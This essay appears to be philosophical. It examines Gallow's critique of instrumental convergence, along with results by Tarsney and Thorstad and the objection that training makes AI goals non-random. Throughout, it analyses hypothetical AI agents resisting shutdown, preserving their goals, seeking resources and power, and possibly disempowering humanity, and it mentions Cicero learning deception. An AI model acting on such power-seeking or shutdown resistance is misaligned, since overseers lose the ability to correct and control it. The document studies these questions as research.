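# Do trained goals undercut Gallow's "Instrumental Divergence"? The objection that AI desires are not random

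## Gallow's question and the assumption that desires are random

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with widely different final goals will probably pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested this claim by asking what a rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random. He found no general bias toward survival, self-improvement or resources. Critics can object that training makes some goals more likely than others, so results about random desires may have little bearing on the AI systems people build.

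### Bostrom's two theses

Gallow's target is an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about superintelligence, meaning AI that reasons far better than any human. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) treats intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph. Intelligence here is roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating decimals of pi. Bostrom wants to stop readers from assuming that a very clever machine would also be wise or kind. He adds in a note that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be hard in practice.

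If the goals could be anything, prediction looks hopeless. Bostrom thinks it isn't, and lists three ways to go about it. Observers can rely on the designers, if the designers are competent enough to give the system the goal they intended. They can look at the human template, if the system is a copy of a human brain. Or, knowing next to nothing about the final goals, they can ask which means would help with nearly all of them. That last approach leads to the instrumental convergence thesis, and Bostrom names five means that he takes to be convergent:

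- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists can go on working for its goal;
- goal-content integrity, because an agent whose final goals change will probably stop serving the old ones;
- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning tends to produce better decisions;
- technological perfection, because better technology gets more of what the agent wants out of the same inputs;
- resource acquisition, because matter and energy can serve almost any project.

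On this view, even an agent with a modest goal can want a lot of resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it really has 32, provided it has no better use for them. Bostrom qualifies these claims more than his critics sometimes acknowledge. He notes that an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and that obtaining new technology and learning to use it takes resources.

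In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the two theses to outline an argument that the "default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. As Gallow summarises the argument, orthogonality makes it unlikely that a superintelligence would have desires like ours, and instrumental convergence makes it a threat whatever it desires, since people could get in its way and are made of atoms it could use.

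The summary leaves out a premise. John Danaher, who reconstructed the chapter on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), lists a first-mover thesis alongside the other two, according to which the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over every rival and so be in a position to shape the whole future. The omission matters a little, because an agent without rivals avoids many of the consequences that make ordinary agents hold back. Danaher's conclusion is also weaker than "default outcome". He derives that the first superintelligence *could* have the power and the reason to do things that cause human extinction. Getting from "could" to "by default" requires a claim about what such an agent would probably do, and Gallow sets out to test that claim.

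### Having power and pursuing it

In his official statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom claims that certain means would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. Gallow separates these two claims. The first is that it would probably be useful for the agent to *have* power, technology or resources, and the second is that it would probably be rational for the agent to *pursue* them.

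An agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful to have. Gallow writes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it, and he might well fail. Whether a pursuit is rational depends on what it requires, how likely it is to succeed, what happens if it fails and what else the agent could be doing. Only the pursuit claim takes these into account, so only it predicts behaviour. Anyone who argues that a superintelligence would probably bring disaster therefore needs a premise about what it would do, and a claim about what it would find useful to have is not enough.

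Gallow thinks informal discussion often conflates the two claims by using the word "incentivised". He also shows that the value claim is easy to establish. If we define power as the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without cost, then power is worth having by definition. Birthday candles that cost nothing are worth having in the same sense, yet nobody expects superintelligent machines to accumulate them.

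Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws the same distinction under the names Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. This example shows more clearly than the billionaire case that an agent's other desires can keep it from pursuing something useful, however good the odds of success. Thorstad also asks for more than Gallow does, since he thinks an argument for catastrophe has to show that AI agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Showing that they would seek some power is not enough, just as many people want a monthly salary without wanting to rule the world.

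A defender of Bostrom might reply that costs shrink as intelligence grows, so a superintelligence would pick up resources that humans leave alone. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent does not want, so anyone who assumes low costs is already assuming something about its desires. This seems right but incomplete. In Bostrom's own example of a self-copying space probe, an agent uses the resources needed for one launch and gains a large part of the observable universe. If the agent cares about resources only as means, we can weigh what it uses against what it gains without knowing much else about it. That comparison is not enough if the agent also cares directly about what it does along the way, for instance if it would rather not launch probes. Gallow's formal model allows such preferences.

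### Sia and her desires

The agent in Gallow's model is Sia, an imagined superintelligence that is perfectly rational about means and whose desires we do not know. A *world* is a complete way things might turn out. Gallow explained to a reader of *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the paper he posted for comment in 2023, that a world includes every region of space and all of history, and that Sia can have preferences even about worlds in which she dies early or never exists. A *desire function* $D$ represents what Sia might want by giving each world $W$ a number $D(W)$, with higher numbers for worlds that better satisfy her desires. The set of all such functions is the space of all possible desires.

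Sia rarely knows which world an act will lead to, so she weighs them. The expected utility of an act $A$ is

$$\sum_{W} D(W)\cdot P_A(W),$$

where $P_A(W)$ is her probability for world $W$ on the supposition that she does $A$. Decision theorists disagree about how to understand that supposition, and the definition works for either of the main camps. A rational Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

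An example with invented numbers shows how the formula separates whether something would be valuable to Sia from whether she pursues it. Suppose Sia wants digits of pi. If she keeps using the computer she has, she is certain to end up in a world she values at 5. If she tries to seize more computers, she has a 40 percent chance of a world she values at 10 and a 60 percent chance that her owners switch her off, leaving a world she values at 0. Having the extra computers would be good for her, since 10 is more than 5, but trying to get them has an expected utility of only 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so she keeps using the one she has. If her chance of success rose above one half, she would try.

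All this assumes that we know $D$, but in Sia's case we don't. Gallow therefore holds the decision fixed (the available acts and what each would probably bring about) and spreads probability over the desire functions. He does not spread probability over the decisions she might face, because he knows of no natural way to do it. Some of his results hold for every decision, and others depend on which one she faces.

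### What "random" means

Let $Q$ be our probability distribution over Sia's possible desires. There are finitely many worlds, $W_1$ to $W_N$, and $D_i$ is the unknown number $D(W_i)$. Gallow counts her desires as randomly sampled when $Q$ meets four conditions.

1. Continuity: for every world $W_i$ and every number $x$, the probability $Q(D_i \le x)$ is well defined, and it is absolutely continuous as $x$ varies. In words, our uncertainty about how much Sia likes a world has a density curve, $q_i$, and no single value carries a lump of probability. Gallow can then ignore exact ties between acts.
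2. Equal means: $\mathbb{E}_Q[D_i] = \mathbb{E}_Q[D_j] = \mu$ for all $i$ and $j$. Before learning anything about Sia, we expect every world to satisfy her equally well.
3. Symmetry: $q_i(\mu + x) = q_i(\mu - x)$ for every $i$ and $x$. She is as likely to like a world by a given margin above the average as to dislike it by the same margin below.
4. Independence: $D_1, D_2, \dots, D_N$ are mutually independent. Learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

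An easy way to satisfy all four conditions is to pick a number between −1 and 1 for each world separately, with every value equally likely. The conditions also allow the spread to differ between worlds, so we could be far less sure of Sia's attitude to one world than to another.

Readers of the 2023 draft found independence the hardest condition to accept. They pointed out that worlds share features, so an agent that likes one world should be expected to like another that differs only in some trivial detail. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, does not assume independence. His "randomly generated" goals represent our ignorance of what an agent finally wants, and his main requirement is that swapping utilities between outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged. He also rules out no utility function in advance, and gives zero probability to an agent that is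 indifferent between all outcomes. His approach avoids an assumption that ignorance alone does not justify, but it doesn't fully answer the readers' objection. If every swap leaves the probabilities unchanged, then the agent's utilities for two nearly identical outcomes are no more closely related than its utilities for two very different ones.

Having defined random desires, Gallow sets a test for convergence. Suppose Sia has $n$ acts to choose from. An act counts as a convergent means if, knowing almost nothing about her desires, we should still give her a better than $1/n$ chance of choosing it. With ten acts, an 11 percent chance is enough. Gallow notes that an act can pass this test and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion, he remarks, are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but neither answer is at all likely. The test is easy to pass, which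 favours Bostrom's side, so a means that fails it has very little claim to be convergent.

### Training, raised and put aside

Gallow himself raises the objection about randomness in his introduction, as the second of two doubts about Bostrom's argument. The first is that a machine might play chess, write emails or direct air traffic without wanting anything at all. The second is that it may be a mistake to infer from orthogonality that Sia's desires are unpredictable unless someone designs them carefully. Even if intelligence is compatible with a huge range of desires, training Sia for a particular task may make her "more likely to have a desire to perform that task" than any other desire. Gallow calls both doubts "fair concerns" but puts them aside "for now". He grants that Sia will have desires and that, "without careful planning", we should think of them as a random sample from the space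 of all possible desires.

Much depends on the phrase "without careful planning", but Gallow does not explain how much planning would be enough, or whether an ordinary training run would count. If it did, the second condition would fail first, because worlds in which Sia performs the task would have a higher expected value for her than worlds in which she doesn't.

Gallow assumes that desires are random because he is trying to accommodate his opponents. Bostrom and those who agree with him warn against projecting human motives onto an alien intelligence, and they hold that we can't infer an agent's desires from its intelligence alone. Gallow reasons that someone who takes this seriously should not build in a bias toward some desires over others. When a reader of the draft doubted that his models matched reality, Gallow replied that his account of rationality was just standard expected utility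 theory, and that any objection should target the distribution over desires. He had picked the most natural distribution he could think of, "trying to be charitable to the thesis" and reading it in light of orthogonality. He asked to be told the right way to understand the thesis if this was wrong.

Gallow's challenge is reasonable, since "likely" in Bostrom's thesis has no clear meaning without a probability distribution. But treating an AI's desires as a random draw is not very faithful to Bostrom. His orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it doesn't follow that goals are chosen at random. Bostrom also doesn't treat all goals as equally likely. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, than one with human-like values, and the first of his three ways of predicting a superintelligence's behaviour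 is to find out who will build it and what they will want it to do. Gallow therefore supplies his opponents with an assumption that Bostrom, their best-known spokesman, never states, though it is hard to see what else could support a prediction made in near-total ignorance of an agent's goals.

Tarsney describes Gallow's argument as primarily negative, finding a lack of support for convergent power-seeking rather than offering a comprehensive case against it. Gallow is blunter in the published paper's closing section. He allows the instrumental convergence thesis "some grains of truth" but judges it "mostly false", because for most of the means on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which random desires make Sia no more likely than not to pursue them. He is more guarded about catastrophe, saying that the grains of truth may be a reason to worry but do not on their own support calling it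 the default outcome. He does not return there to the effect of training, but he ends by saying that the dangers of AI are hard to identify from the armchair and calling for "more careful empirical work" on what kinds of desires future AI systems are likely to have, or whether they are likely to have any.

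## What follows if desires are random

Gallow first considers one-off decisions, then decisions that Sia makes over several steps. His results for one-off decisions support his scepticism about Bostrom's thesis. The multi-step results support that scepticism less, and they depend heavily on whether Sia's attitudes to different worlds are independent.

### Any two acts are equally likely to win

According to Proposition 3 in Gallow's paper, for any two acts A and B in any one-off decision, randomly sampled desires are just as likely to make A more rational than B as the reverse.

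To see why, let $c_i = P_A(W_i) - P_B(W_i)$, which is how much more probable world $W_i$ is if Sia does A than if she does B. The difference between the two expected utilities is

$$Z = \sum_i c_i D_i.$$

Sia prefers A when $Z$ is positive and B when $Z$ is negative. The probabilities for each act add up to 1, so the $c_i$ add up to 0, and we can subtract the common mean $\mu$ from every $D_i$ without changing the total:

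$$Z = \sum_i c_i (D_i - \mu).$$

By symmetry and independence, reversing the signs of all these terms at once gives an equally probable set of desires. This turns $Z$ into $-Z$, so $Z$ is as likely to be positive as negative. If the two acts have different prospects, continuity rules out ties, so each act is preferred half the time.

For every Sia who prefers A, there is an equally probable mirror-image Sia, with all her likes and dislikes reversed, who prefers B. This holds even if A is seizing a power station and B is watering the garden. The proof works as long as each set of desires is as probable as its mirror image. This is a weaker condition than Gallow assumes, since independence is only one way to guarantee it.

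### Acts that leave less to chance

With three or more acts, Proposition 3 doesn't determine how often each one is best. For Proposition 4, Gallow assumes that our uncertainty about how strongly Sia desires each world follows the same normal (bell-shaped) curve. He also assumes a "grand world" decision, in which each world is detailed enough that only one of the available acts could lead to it. Sia can then care about her acts as well as their outcomes. For instance, if she wants digits of pi, she might prefer not to interrupt her calculations to repurpose humanity's atoms.

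Under these assumptions, the standard deviation of our uncertainty about A's expected utility is proportional to

$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}.$$

This quantity is 1 if A can lead to only one world, about 0.71 if it leads to either of two worlds with equal probability, and 0.1 if it leads to any of a hundred with equal probability. When many worlds are possible, Sia's likes and dislikes tend to cancel out, so the act probably has a middling expected utility. An act whose result is certain has a better chance of being excellent by her standards. It also has a better chance of being terrible, but that doesn't matter because she chooses only the act with the highest expected utility. Sia is therefore more likely to choose an act the more predictable its result is. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, her probabilities of choosing them are about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

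This effect can't give any act more than a 50 percent chance of being the best, because the best act has to beat every rival and, by Proposition 3, an act beats any given rival only half the time. Gallow also sees no reason to think that the means on Bostrom's list generally leave less to chance. Cognitive enhancement may well leave more to chance, since Sia can't foresee what she would choose with an enhanced mind. A world without humans might be more predictable, but the outcome of an attempt to get rid of them would depend on how they fought back.

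Proposition 5 implies that in a grand world decision with $n$ acts, Sia has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$ chance of choosing any given one. For each of the $n-1$ alternatives, she has an even chance of preferring the given act to it. Learning that she prefers the act to some alternatives is evidence that she likes it a good deal, which can only raise the chance that she prefers it to the others. Multiplying the halves together therefore gives a lower bound, which is 25 percent for three acts, 12.5 percent for four and about 0.2 percent for ten. If one of Sia's three options is to disempower humanity, random desires give her at least a one-in-four chance of choosing it. The figure depends on how we count options, since dividing the harmless ones more finely lowers the minimum.

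### Keeping desires and keeping options open

In a multi-step decision, Sia can form a contingency plan specifying what she would do at every choice she might face. Philosophers disagree about how she should use it. A *resolute* agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it. A *sophisticated* agent works backwards, predicting what she will want to do at each later step and treating that as given. The two agents can choose differently when they foresee that they will want to abandon the plan that looks best now. If Sia is resolute, a multi-step decision is in effect a single choice between plans, so Gallow can apply Propositions 3 to 5 to the plans.

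This produces a strong bias in one of his examples. Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are ten prizes, she has to take the last if she gets that far, and we are equally uncertain about how much she would like each. Only one of her ten plans starts with taking the first prize, and it is the best plan only if she likes that prize more than the other nine. The chance of that is 10 percent, so the chance that she waits on day one is 90 percent. The odds are the same for a sophisticated Sia, who compares the first prize with the best of those still to come. With a hundred prizes, the chance of waiting would be 99 percent.

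Saying that Gallow finds little bias is therefore too simple. Sia has two options on day one, so by Gallow's own test waiting counts as a convergent means if its probability is above 50 percent. The 90 percent figure is consistent with the 50 percent ceiling because the ceiling applies to single plans, while the 90 percent is the combined probability of the nine plans that begin with waiting.

A similar mechanism favours keeping one's desires. In Gallow's example, Sia can either change her desires, in which case she will later choose *a*, or keep them and choose whichever she prefers of *a* and *b*. Changing them leads to one possible world, while keeping them lets her choose between two, so Gallow concludes that she is more than 50 percent likely to keep them. If we are equally uncertain about all three worlds, the figure is two thirds, because each is equally likely to be her favourite.

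Exceptions include a Sia who wants only to press a button that will change her desires. Still, Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and he accepts that Sia may be unlikely to let people shut her down to change her desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it still has. A critic replied online that the failure occurs when the agent decides to drop the goal. This fits Gallow's model, in which Sia's present desires rank whole histories, including what happens after her desires change.

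A bias toward choices can work against survival, as Gallow shows with a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most plans begin with playing, so a resolute Sia with normally sampled desires is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. But the example depends on an odd rule. The safe option ends Sia's choices and the dangerous one prolongs them, whereas usually death ends them.

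### Likely plans and likely first moves

Probably the best objection to Gallow's conclusion came from a reader of his draft, who said his models leave out actions like those on Bostrom's list, which put an agent in a better position for later. The reader proposed a world whose state is a list of a thousand numbers, in which Sia acts for a million steps. She can make small edits to the numbers or improve her technology so that later edits have more effect. The reader expected most agents with random desires to gain capability early and use it afterwards.

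Gallow answered that he was trying to prove things about every decision rather than about one model, and that a resolute Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. He also saw two opposing biases. If gaining power leads to more choices, then more plans begin by gaining power, which favors it, but those plans also leave more to chance, which counts against it. He had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in the reader's example.

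The reader replied that comparing plans in pairs was a mistake. One plan might consist of a million small edits, and another might improve technology once and then make 999,999 larger edits. Sia may be equally likely to prefer either, but almost all of the *best* plans could begin by improving technology. The reader suggested removing both of Gallow's biases by making the world fully predictable and keeping the number of available actions the same after the improvement. The improvement would then change only the size of an edit, for example from 0.01 to 0.1.

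The reader is right about the logic, as the prize game shows, but the example doesn't turn out as the reader expected if we keep all of Gallow's conditions. Suppose each plan is certain to lead to its own world, and we are equally and independently uncertain about how much Sia likes each world. Then every plan is equally likely to be best, and the chance that Sia starts by improving her technology is the share of plans that start that way. Since the number of actions never changes, that share is no bigger than for any other first move. Larger edits would attract her if she valued similar worlds similarly, because going further in a direction she liked would then tend to get her more of what she wanted, but independence rules this out.

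### Dropping independence

In the discussion of Gallow's draft, one critic suggested replacing the independence assumption with a distribution under which Sia's attitudes to similar worlds are related. A toy example, not taken from Gallow or his readers, shows how much difference this could make.

Suppose Sia cares only about the level of a lake. Let $x$ be the change in the level in metres, and let her desire function be $D(x) = a \cdot x$, where $a$ is a random number whose probability density is symmetric about zero. She wants the lake higher if $a$ is positive and lower if it is negative. She can take a small pump, which can raise or lower the lake by exactly 1 metre, or a large one, which can raise or lower it by exactly 10. Her four possible plans would change the level by −10, −1, +1 and +10 metres.

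Three of Gallow's four conditions hold. The agent's attitude to each outcome has a density curve, has a mean of zero, and is symmetric about that mean. The fourth condition, independence, fails because one value of $D$ determines all the others.

Proposition 3 still holds. Between any two of the four outcomes, Sia prefers the higher level when $a$ is positive and the lower level when it is negative, so she prefers each half the time. This is true even of raising the lake by 1 metre and raising it by 10, because if she wants the lake low, she prefers the smaller rise. But she always takes the large pump, because it can give her $10|a|$, while the small pump can give her at most $|a|$.

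This is partly because she feels more strongly about large changes than about small ones, which Gallow's conditions allow. We can separate the two effects by using normal curves and changing one assumption at a time.

| How Sia values the four outcomes | Chance that she prefers one given outcome to another | Chance that she takes the large pump |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with equal spread | 50% | 50% |
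| Independently, with ten times the spread at ±10 | 50% | about 73% |
| As $a \cdot x$ | 50% | 100% |

The middle column stays the same while the last column goes from no bias to certainty. So we can't infer whether Sia will probably acquire the larger resource just from knowing that any two plans are equally likely to beat each other. Proposition 5 fails here, because it gives each of four plans at least a 12.5 percent chance of being best, and the two plans that use the small pump are never best.

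The example leaves out the drawbacks of acquiring resources, which matter a great deal to Gallow's argument. If taking the large pump lowered Sia's utility by $c$, she would take it only when $9|a|$ was greater than $c$. If she wanted the lake to rise by exactly 1 metre, she would have no use for the large pump. Gallow's claim that there are *some* decisions in which random desires don't favour resources is still true, but equal odds between plans don't imply a general absence of bias toward resources.

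Thorstad reads Gallow as showing that nobody can establish problematic power-seeking without more substantive assumptions about what artificial agents are like and what motivates them. The lake example is consistent with this, because it assumes that Sia cares about one quantity and always wants either more or less of it. But independence is also a substantive assumption, because it amounts to assuming that Sia doesn't care about any feature that many worlds share. Ignorance of her desires gives us no reason to believe that.

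### Power as a larger set of options

Tarsney doesn't assume independence and still derives a bias toward power. His definition of a random agent is stricter than Gallow's in one respect, because it treats all outcomes alike, whereas Gallow allows us to be more uncertain about some worlds than others.

Tarsney calls a probability distribution over final outcomes a *lottery*. An agent's strategies determine which lotteries it can bring about, and it has more power when it has a larger set of lotteries to choose from. His Proposition 1 concerns a choice between two positions, one of which offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. A random agent is more than 50 percent likely to choose the position with the larger set. It can't do worse there, because its favourite lottery from the smaller set is still available. If the two positions are equally good, it picks at random. But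 for some utility functions an extra lottery is better than anything in the smaller set, and these functions have a positive probability because Tarsney rules no utility function out.

Proposition 2 requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. The agent can then improve on its favourite lottery from the smaller set by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Only the larger set contains this improved lottery, so the agent chooses the larger set with probability 1. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power might expand an agent's options in this way. He thinks survival usually does too, because a living agent could get roughly the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. An agent will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain power of this kind.

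These results are more favourable to Bostrom than Gallow's are, but they rarely apply directly. Tarsney acknowledges that most real choices involve trade-offs, with each act closing off something that another leaves open. The problem is worse in a grand world decision, because no two acts can lead to the same world, so one set of lotteries never contains the other. Tarsney only briefly considers agents with feelings about their own actions. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it as likely to be drawn to seeking power as averse to it, so it might still be more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

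He also has a looser measure of power, which counts one set as at least as large as another if it contains a copy of the other after some outcomes are swapped. A random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one. This fits the prize game, where waiting leaves nine outcomes open and taking the first prize leaves one. But it doesn't capture the large pump's advantage. Each pump gives Sia two possible outcomes, so they give equal power by this measure, even though a Sia who values the lake's level as $a \cdot x$ always takes the large one.

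Tarsney then proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and face equal chances of the other nine. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12 and leave the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that considers nine outcomes perfect and one worthless will prefer the first position, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that considers one outcome perfect and nine worthless will prefer the second, which gives it 3/12 instead of 1/9. The more popular position therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common, and we can't infer that from our ignorance of an agent's goals.

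The gap in the ranking matters less when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No expected utility maximiser could do better. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so Tarsney expects it to tempt most such agents unless their prospects are already very good or the downsides of pursuing it are very large. He thinks we may learn relatively little about AI agents from instrumental convergence in a world like ours, where pursuing power is risky and even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power. One agent can also gain power in his sense without anyone else losing any. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever toppings another suggested, they all have absolute power over the pizza.

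Tarsney doesn't calculate how likely power-seeking is, but he remarks that a 50 percent chance of it in the first superintelligent agent would be "more than enough to worry about". He would most like to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when it has a limited chance of success and failure would leave it much worse off. Estimating this would require well-motivated assumptions about how much worse off it would be and about the distribution its utility function is drawn from.

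## The objection that training selects goals

Tarsney leaves open which distribution an AI agent's goals come from. For the systems that companies build and release, the obvious candidate is the distribution that training produces. Developers repeatedly adjust a system until it does well at the tasks they set, so it would be strange if its goals were random.

### The argument step by step

The objection has three premises and a conclusion.

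1. Gallow's results describe what an agent would probably do if its desires were a random sample of all possible desires.
2. Deployed AI systems, meaning those in actual use, get their desires from training.
3. Training makes some desires more likely than others.
4. Therefore, we can't rely on Gallow's results to predict what deployed systems will do.

Premise 1 has an exception, because Gallow's Proposition 1 doesn't involve probabilities. If two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desire functions favour one and infinitely many favour the other. This holds however an agent acquired its desires. But Gallow accepts that the proposition doesn't count against the instrumental convergence thesis, which is about what agents are *likely* to do.

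Premise 2 assumes, as Gallow does, that AI systems have desires. It leaves open how closely those desires match what the developers intended. In the older picture, as Richard Ngo (2021) explains in *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, a programmer writes an objective function, a formula for scoring outcomes, and the machine uses it to choose actions, as the chess computer Deep Blue did. Developers now use the objective function mainly during training, to adjust the system's parameters. Once deployed, the system acts on whatever it has learned, which may not be the objective. A reader pointed out that some systems, such as the Go program KataGo, keep training while people use them, and Ngo agreed that the line between training and deployment isn't sharp. The objection doesn't need a sharp line, since training during deployment can also make some goals more likely than others.

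Premise 3 would be doubtful if developers first made a system intelligent and then put in any goal they liked. Ngo reports Ben Garfinkel's view that people who inferred danger from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis assumed this process. For instance, they talked about "loading a utility function" into an already intelligent system. Ngo thinks this describes some programs accurately. Monte Carlo tree search picks moves in a game by exploring possible continuations and scoring the results. A programmer can make the program very good at losing by reversing the sign of every score.

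That reversed program is a real counterpart of the mirror-image Sia in Gallow's proof of Proposition 3. A typical machine learning system becomes skilled by training on a particular objective, so we have no reason to think its mirror image is equally probable. For example, a chess system that played to lose would have scored badly throughout training.

Ngo also describes an intermediate case, in which a system first learns general skills from a huge body of text and then gets most of its goals from a second stage of training. Developers could then combine similar skills with many different goals. But they would still choose which goals to aim for, so not all goals would be equally likely.

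### Which of Gallow's conditions fail

Gallow's distribution represents our uncertainty about Sia's desires. The objection is therefore that knowing how developers trained a system gives us evidence about what it wants.

This knowledge changes the distribution over Sia's desires. If developers trained her to answer questions correctly, we should expect her to like worlds with correct answers more than worlds without them, so the condition of equal means fails.

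Training also gives the distribution structure, because it rewards a system for features that many situations share, such as a correct answer or a won game. If we learn that Sia likes one world with such a feature, we should expect her to like others that have it, so independence fails too. This can happen even when we have no idea which features she cares about and all the means stay equal, as in the example of the lake. Continuity may also fail. A system that cares only about finishing its task is exactly indifferent between any two acts that are equally likely to finish it, and Gallow's conditions rule out such ties.

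Thorstad's 2026 paper gives an example of how odd the predictions can become without this structure. His target is a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who represent an agent's goals as rewards for being in various states. They count the ways of reassigning the rewards among the states and show that, in a certain sense, most reassignments favour keeping options open. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so most reassignments favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If the network is large enough, most reassignments, counted in the same way, favour entering it.

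Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If they accept the result, they must also accept that engineers could remove the threat by teaching AI agents about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would value the sheep-counting states similarly because they are so alike, they give up the kind of counting that led them to expect agents to resist shutdown.

Gallow's conditions can produce the same oddity. Suppose Sia can choose from a thousand ways of counting sheep and three other futures, and we are independently and equally uncertain about how much she likes each. Her favourite then has a better than 99 percent chance of involving sheep. We would not expect this of a system that had learned to care about anything broader than exactly how it counts.

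### Training can push either way

A toy example, which comes from none of these papers, shows what happens when the means differ. Sia can do her task directly, which is certain to lead to world $T$, or gather resources first, which is certain to lead to world $R$. Our uncertainty about how much she likes each world follows a normal curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and her attitudes to the two worlds are independent. Her chance of gathering resources is

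$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_R - \mu_T}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\mu_T$ are the means for the two worlds and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $x$.

With equal means, the chance is 50 percent, as Proposition 3 requires. If training raises $\mu_T$ by one standard deviation, the chance falls to about 24 percent, and if it raises $\mu_R$ by that much instead, the chance rises to about 76 percent. Neither trained distribution is random in Gallow's sense, so we can't tell from non-randomness alone whether Sia has become more or less likely to gather resources.

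People have suggested that training could push agents away from seeking power or toward it. The ML Safety Newsletter, in its summary of Gallow's draft, added that developers can train agents to be averse to power. A reader found this weak because Cicero, an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy, still learned strategic deception. Ngo predicts that if training is rich and difficult enough, agents will come to want survival, resources, knowledge and power for their own sake, because agents with those desires will do better in it. He adds that training environments differ considerably from the real world and might reward very different goals.

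Gallow's results may not hold even approximately for trained systems whose desires are close to random, though a defender might argue that they do. Suppose each of Sia's two acts could lead to any of a hundred worlds, all equally likely. Her independent likes and dislikes mostly cancel out, but a shift that affects all the worlds of one act doesn't. If training raises the mean for the direct route's worlds by only a tenth of a standard deviation, her chance of gathering resources falls to 24 percent. Gallow's worlds are complete histories, so most acts could lead to far more than a hundred of them, and an even smaller shift could have the same effect.

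In this model, training Sia for a task pushes her toward whichever act is more likely to get the task done, which need not be the direct route. As before, each act could lead to a hundred worlds. Suppose she completes the task in 90 of the worlds for the direct route and 95 of those for gathering resources. If training raises the mean for every world with a completed task by two standard deviations, she has about a 76 percent chance of gathering resources. If we swap the 90 and the 95, the chance is about 24 percent.

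The direction of the push therefore depends on the task. Gallow imagines a Sia who wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would keep you waiting, so she has a reason not to. A Sia who wants digits of pi might well do better with more computers.

### Possible goals and likely goals

If AI goals aren't a random draw from all possible goals, it's unclear how much we can learn by asking what most possible goals are like. In the comments on Ngo's post, one reader compared advanced AI to a die that we know is loaded. If we first thought that only one of its symbols was bad and then learned that all but one were, the commenter argued, we should become much more worried, even though we know the symbols aren't equally likely. Ngo replied, with an example he credits to Garfinkel, that almost all the ways to put together a car leave out the steering wheel, but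 we can learn very little from this about the cars people build.

They also disagreed about how many goals are dangerous. The commenter thought that the "vast majority" of possible goals would lead a superintelligence to cause a catastrophe. Ngo objected that Bostrom says only that the same means are useful for a "wide range" of goals, though he later noted that Bostrom writes "almost all" in the paragraph before his official statement. As evidence, the commenter said that people had tried hard to describe a safe goal and failed. Even the goal of placing a strawberry on a plate and then doing nothing else seemed to go wrong once they worked out the details. Ngo replied that he could have that goal himself without causing a catastrophe. He thought the failures showed only that nobody knows how to express such a goal as a simple utility function that is safe to put into a superintelligent machine.

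The commenter then asked Ngo to imagine that aliens had put him in a giant robot's body and ordered him to move a berry. Would he obey if he could easily overpower them and rescue everyone back on Earth? This is weak evidence about AI, because a human in a robot's body would still have many desires unrelated to berries, and we don't know whether a trained AI would have anything comparable. Ngo thought the commenter was arguing in a circle by assuming that goals are unbounded by default. The commenter denied this, but thought there was a 50% chance that people had become more alarmed than the original arguments justified.

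The die and the car differ mainly in what we know about how they were made. We know that people who build cars want to steer them. If all we know about a die is that it is loaded, we should bet on a single roll as if it were fair. Similarly, if training is equally likely to have raised the mean for $T$ or for $R$, Sia's chance of gathering resources is the average of 24 and 76 percent, which is 50 percent. So a critic of Gallow needs some evidence about which way training pushes, beyond the fact that it isn't random.

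We have some evidence about which goals training favours, since developers reward systems for completing tasks and try to discourage the harmful behaviour they notice. This bias also matters when there are many systems. A thousand systems trained in the same way will tend to make the same choice, whereas a thousand agents with separately drawn random desires would split about evenly.

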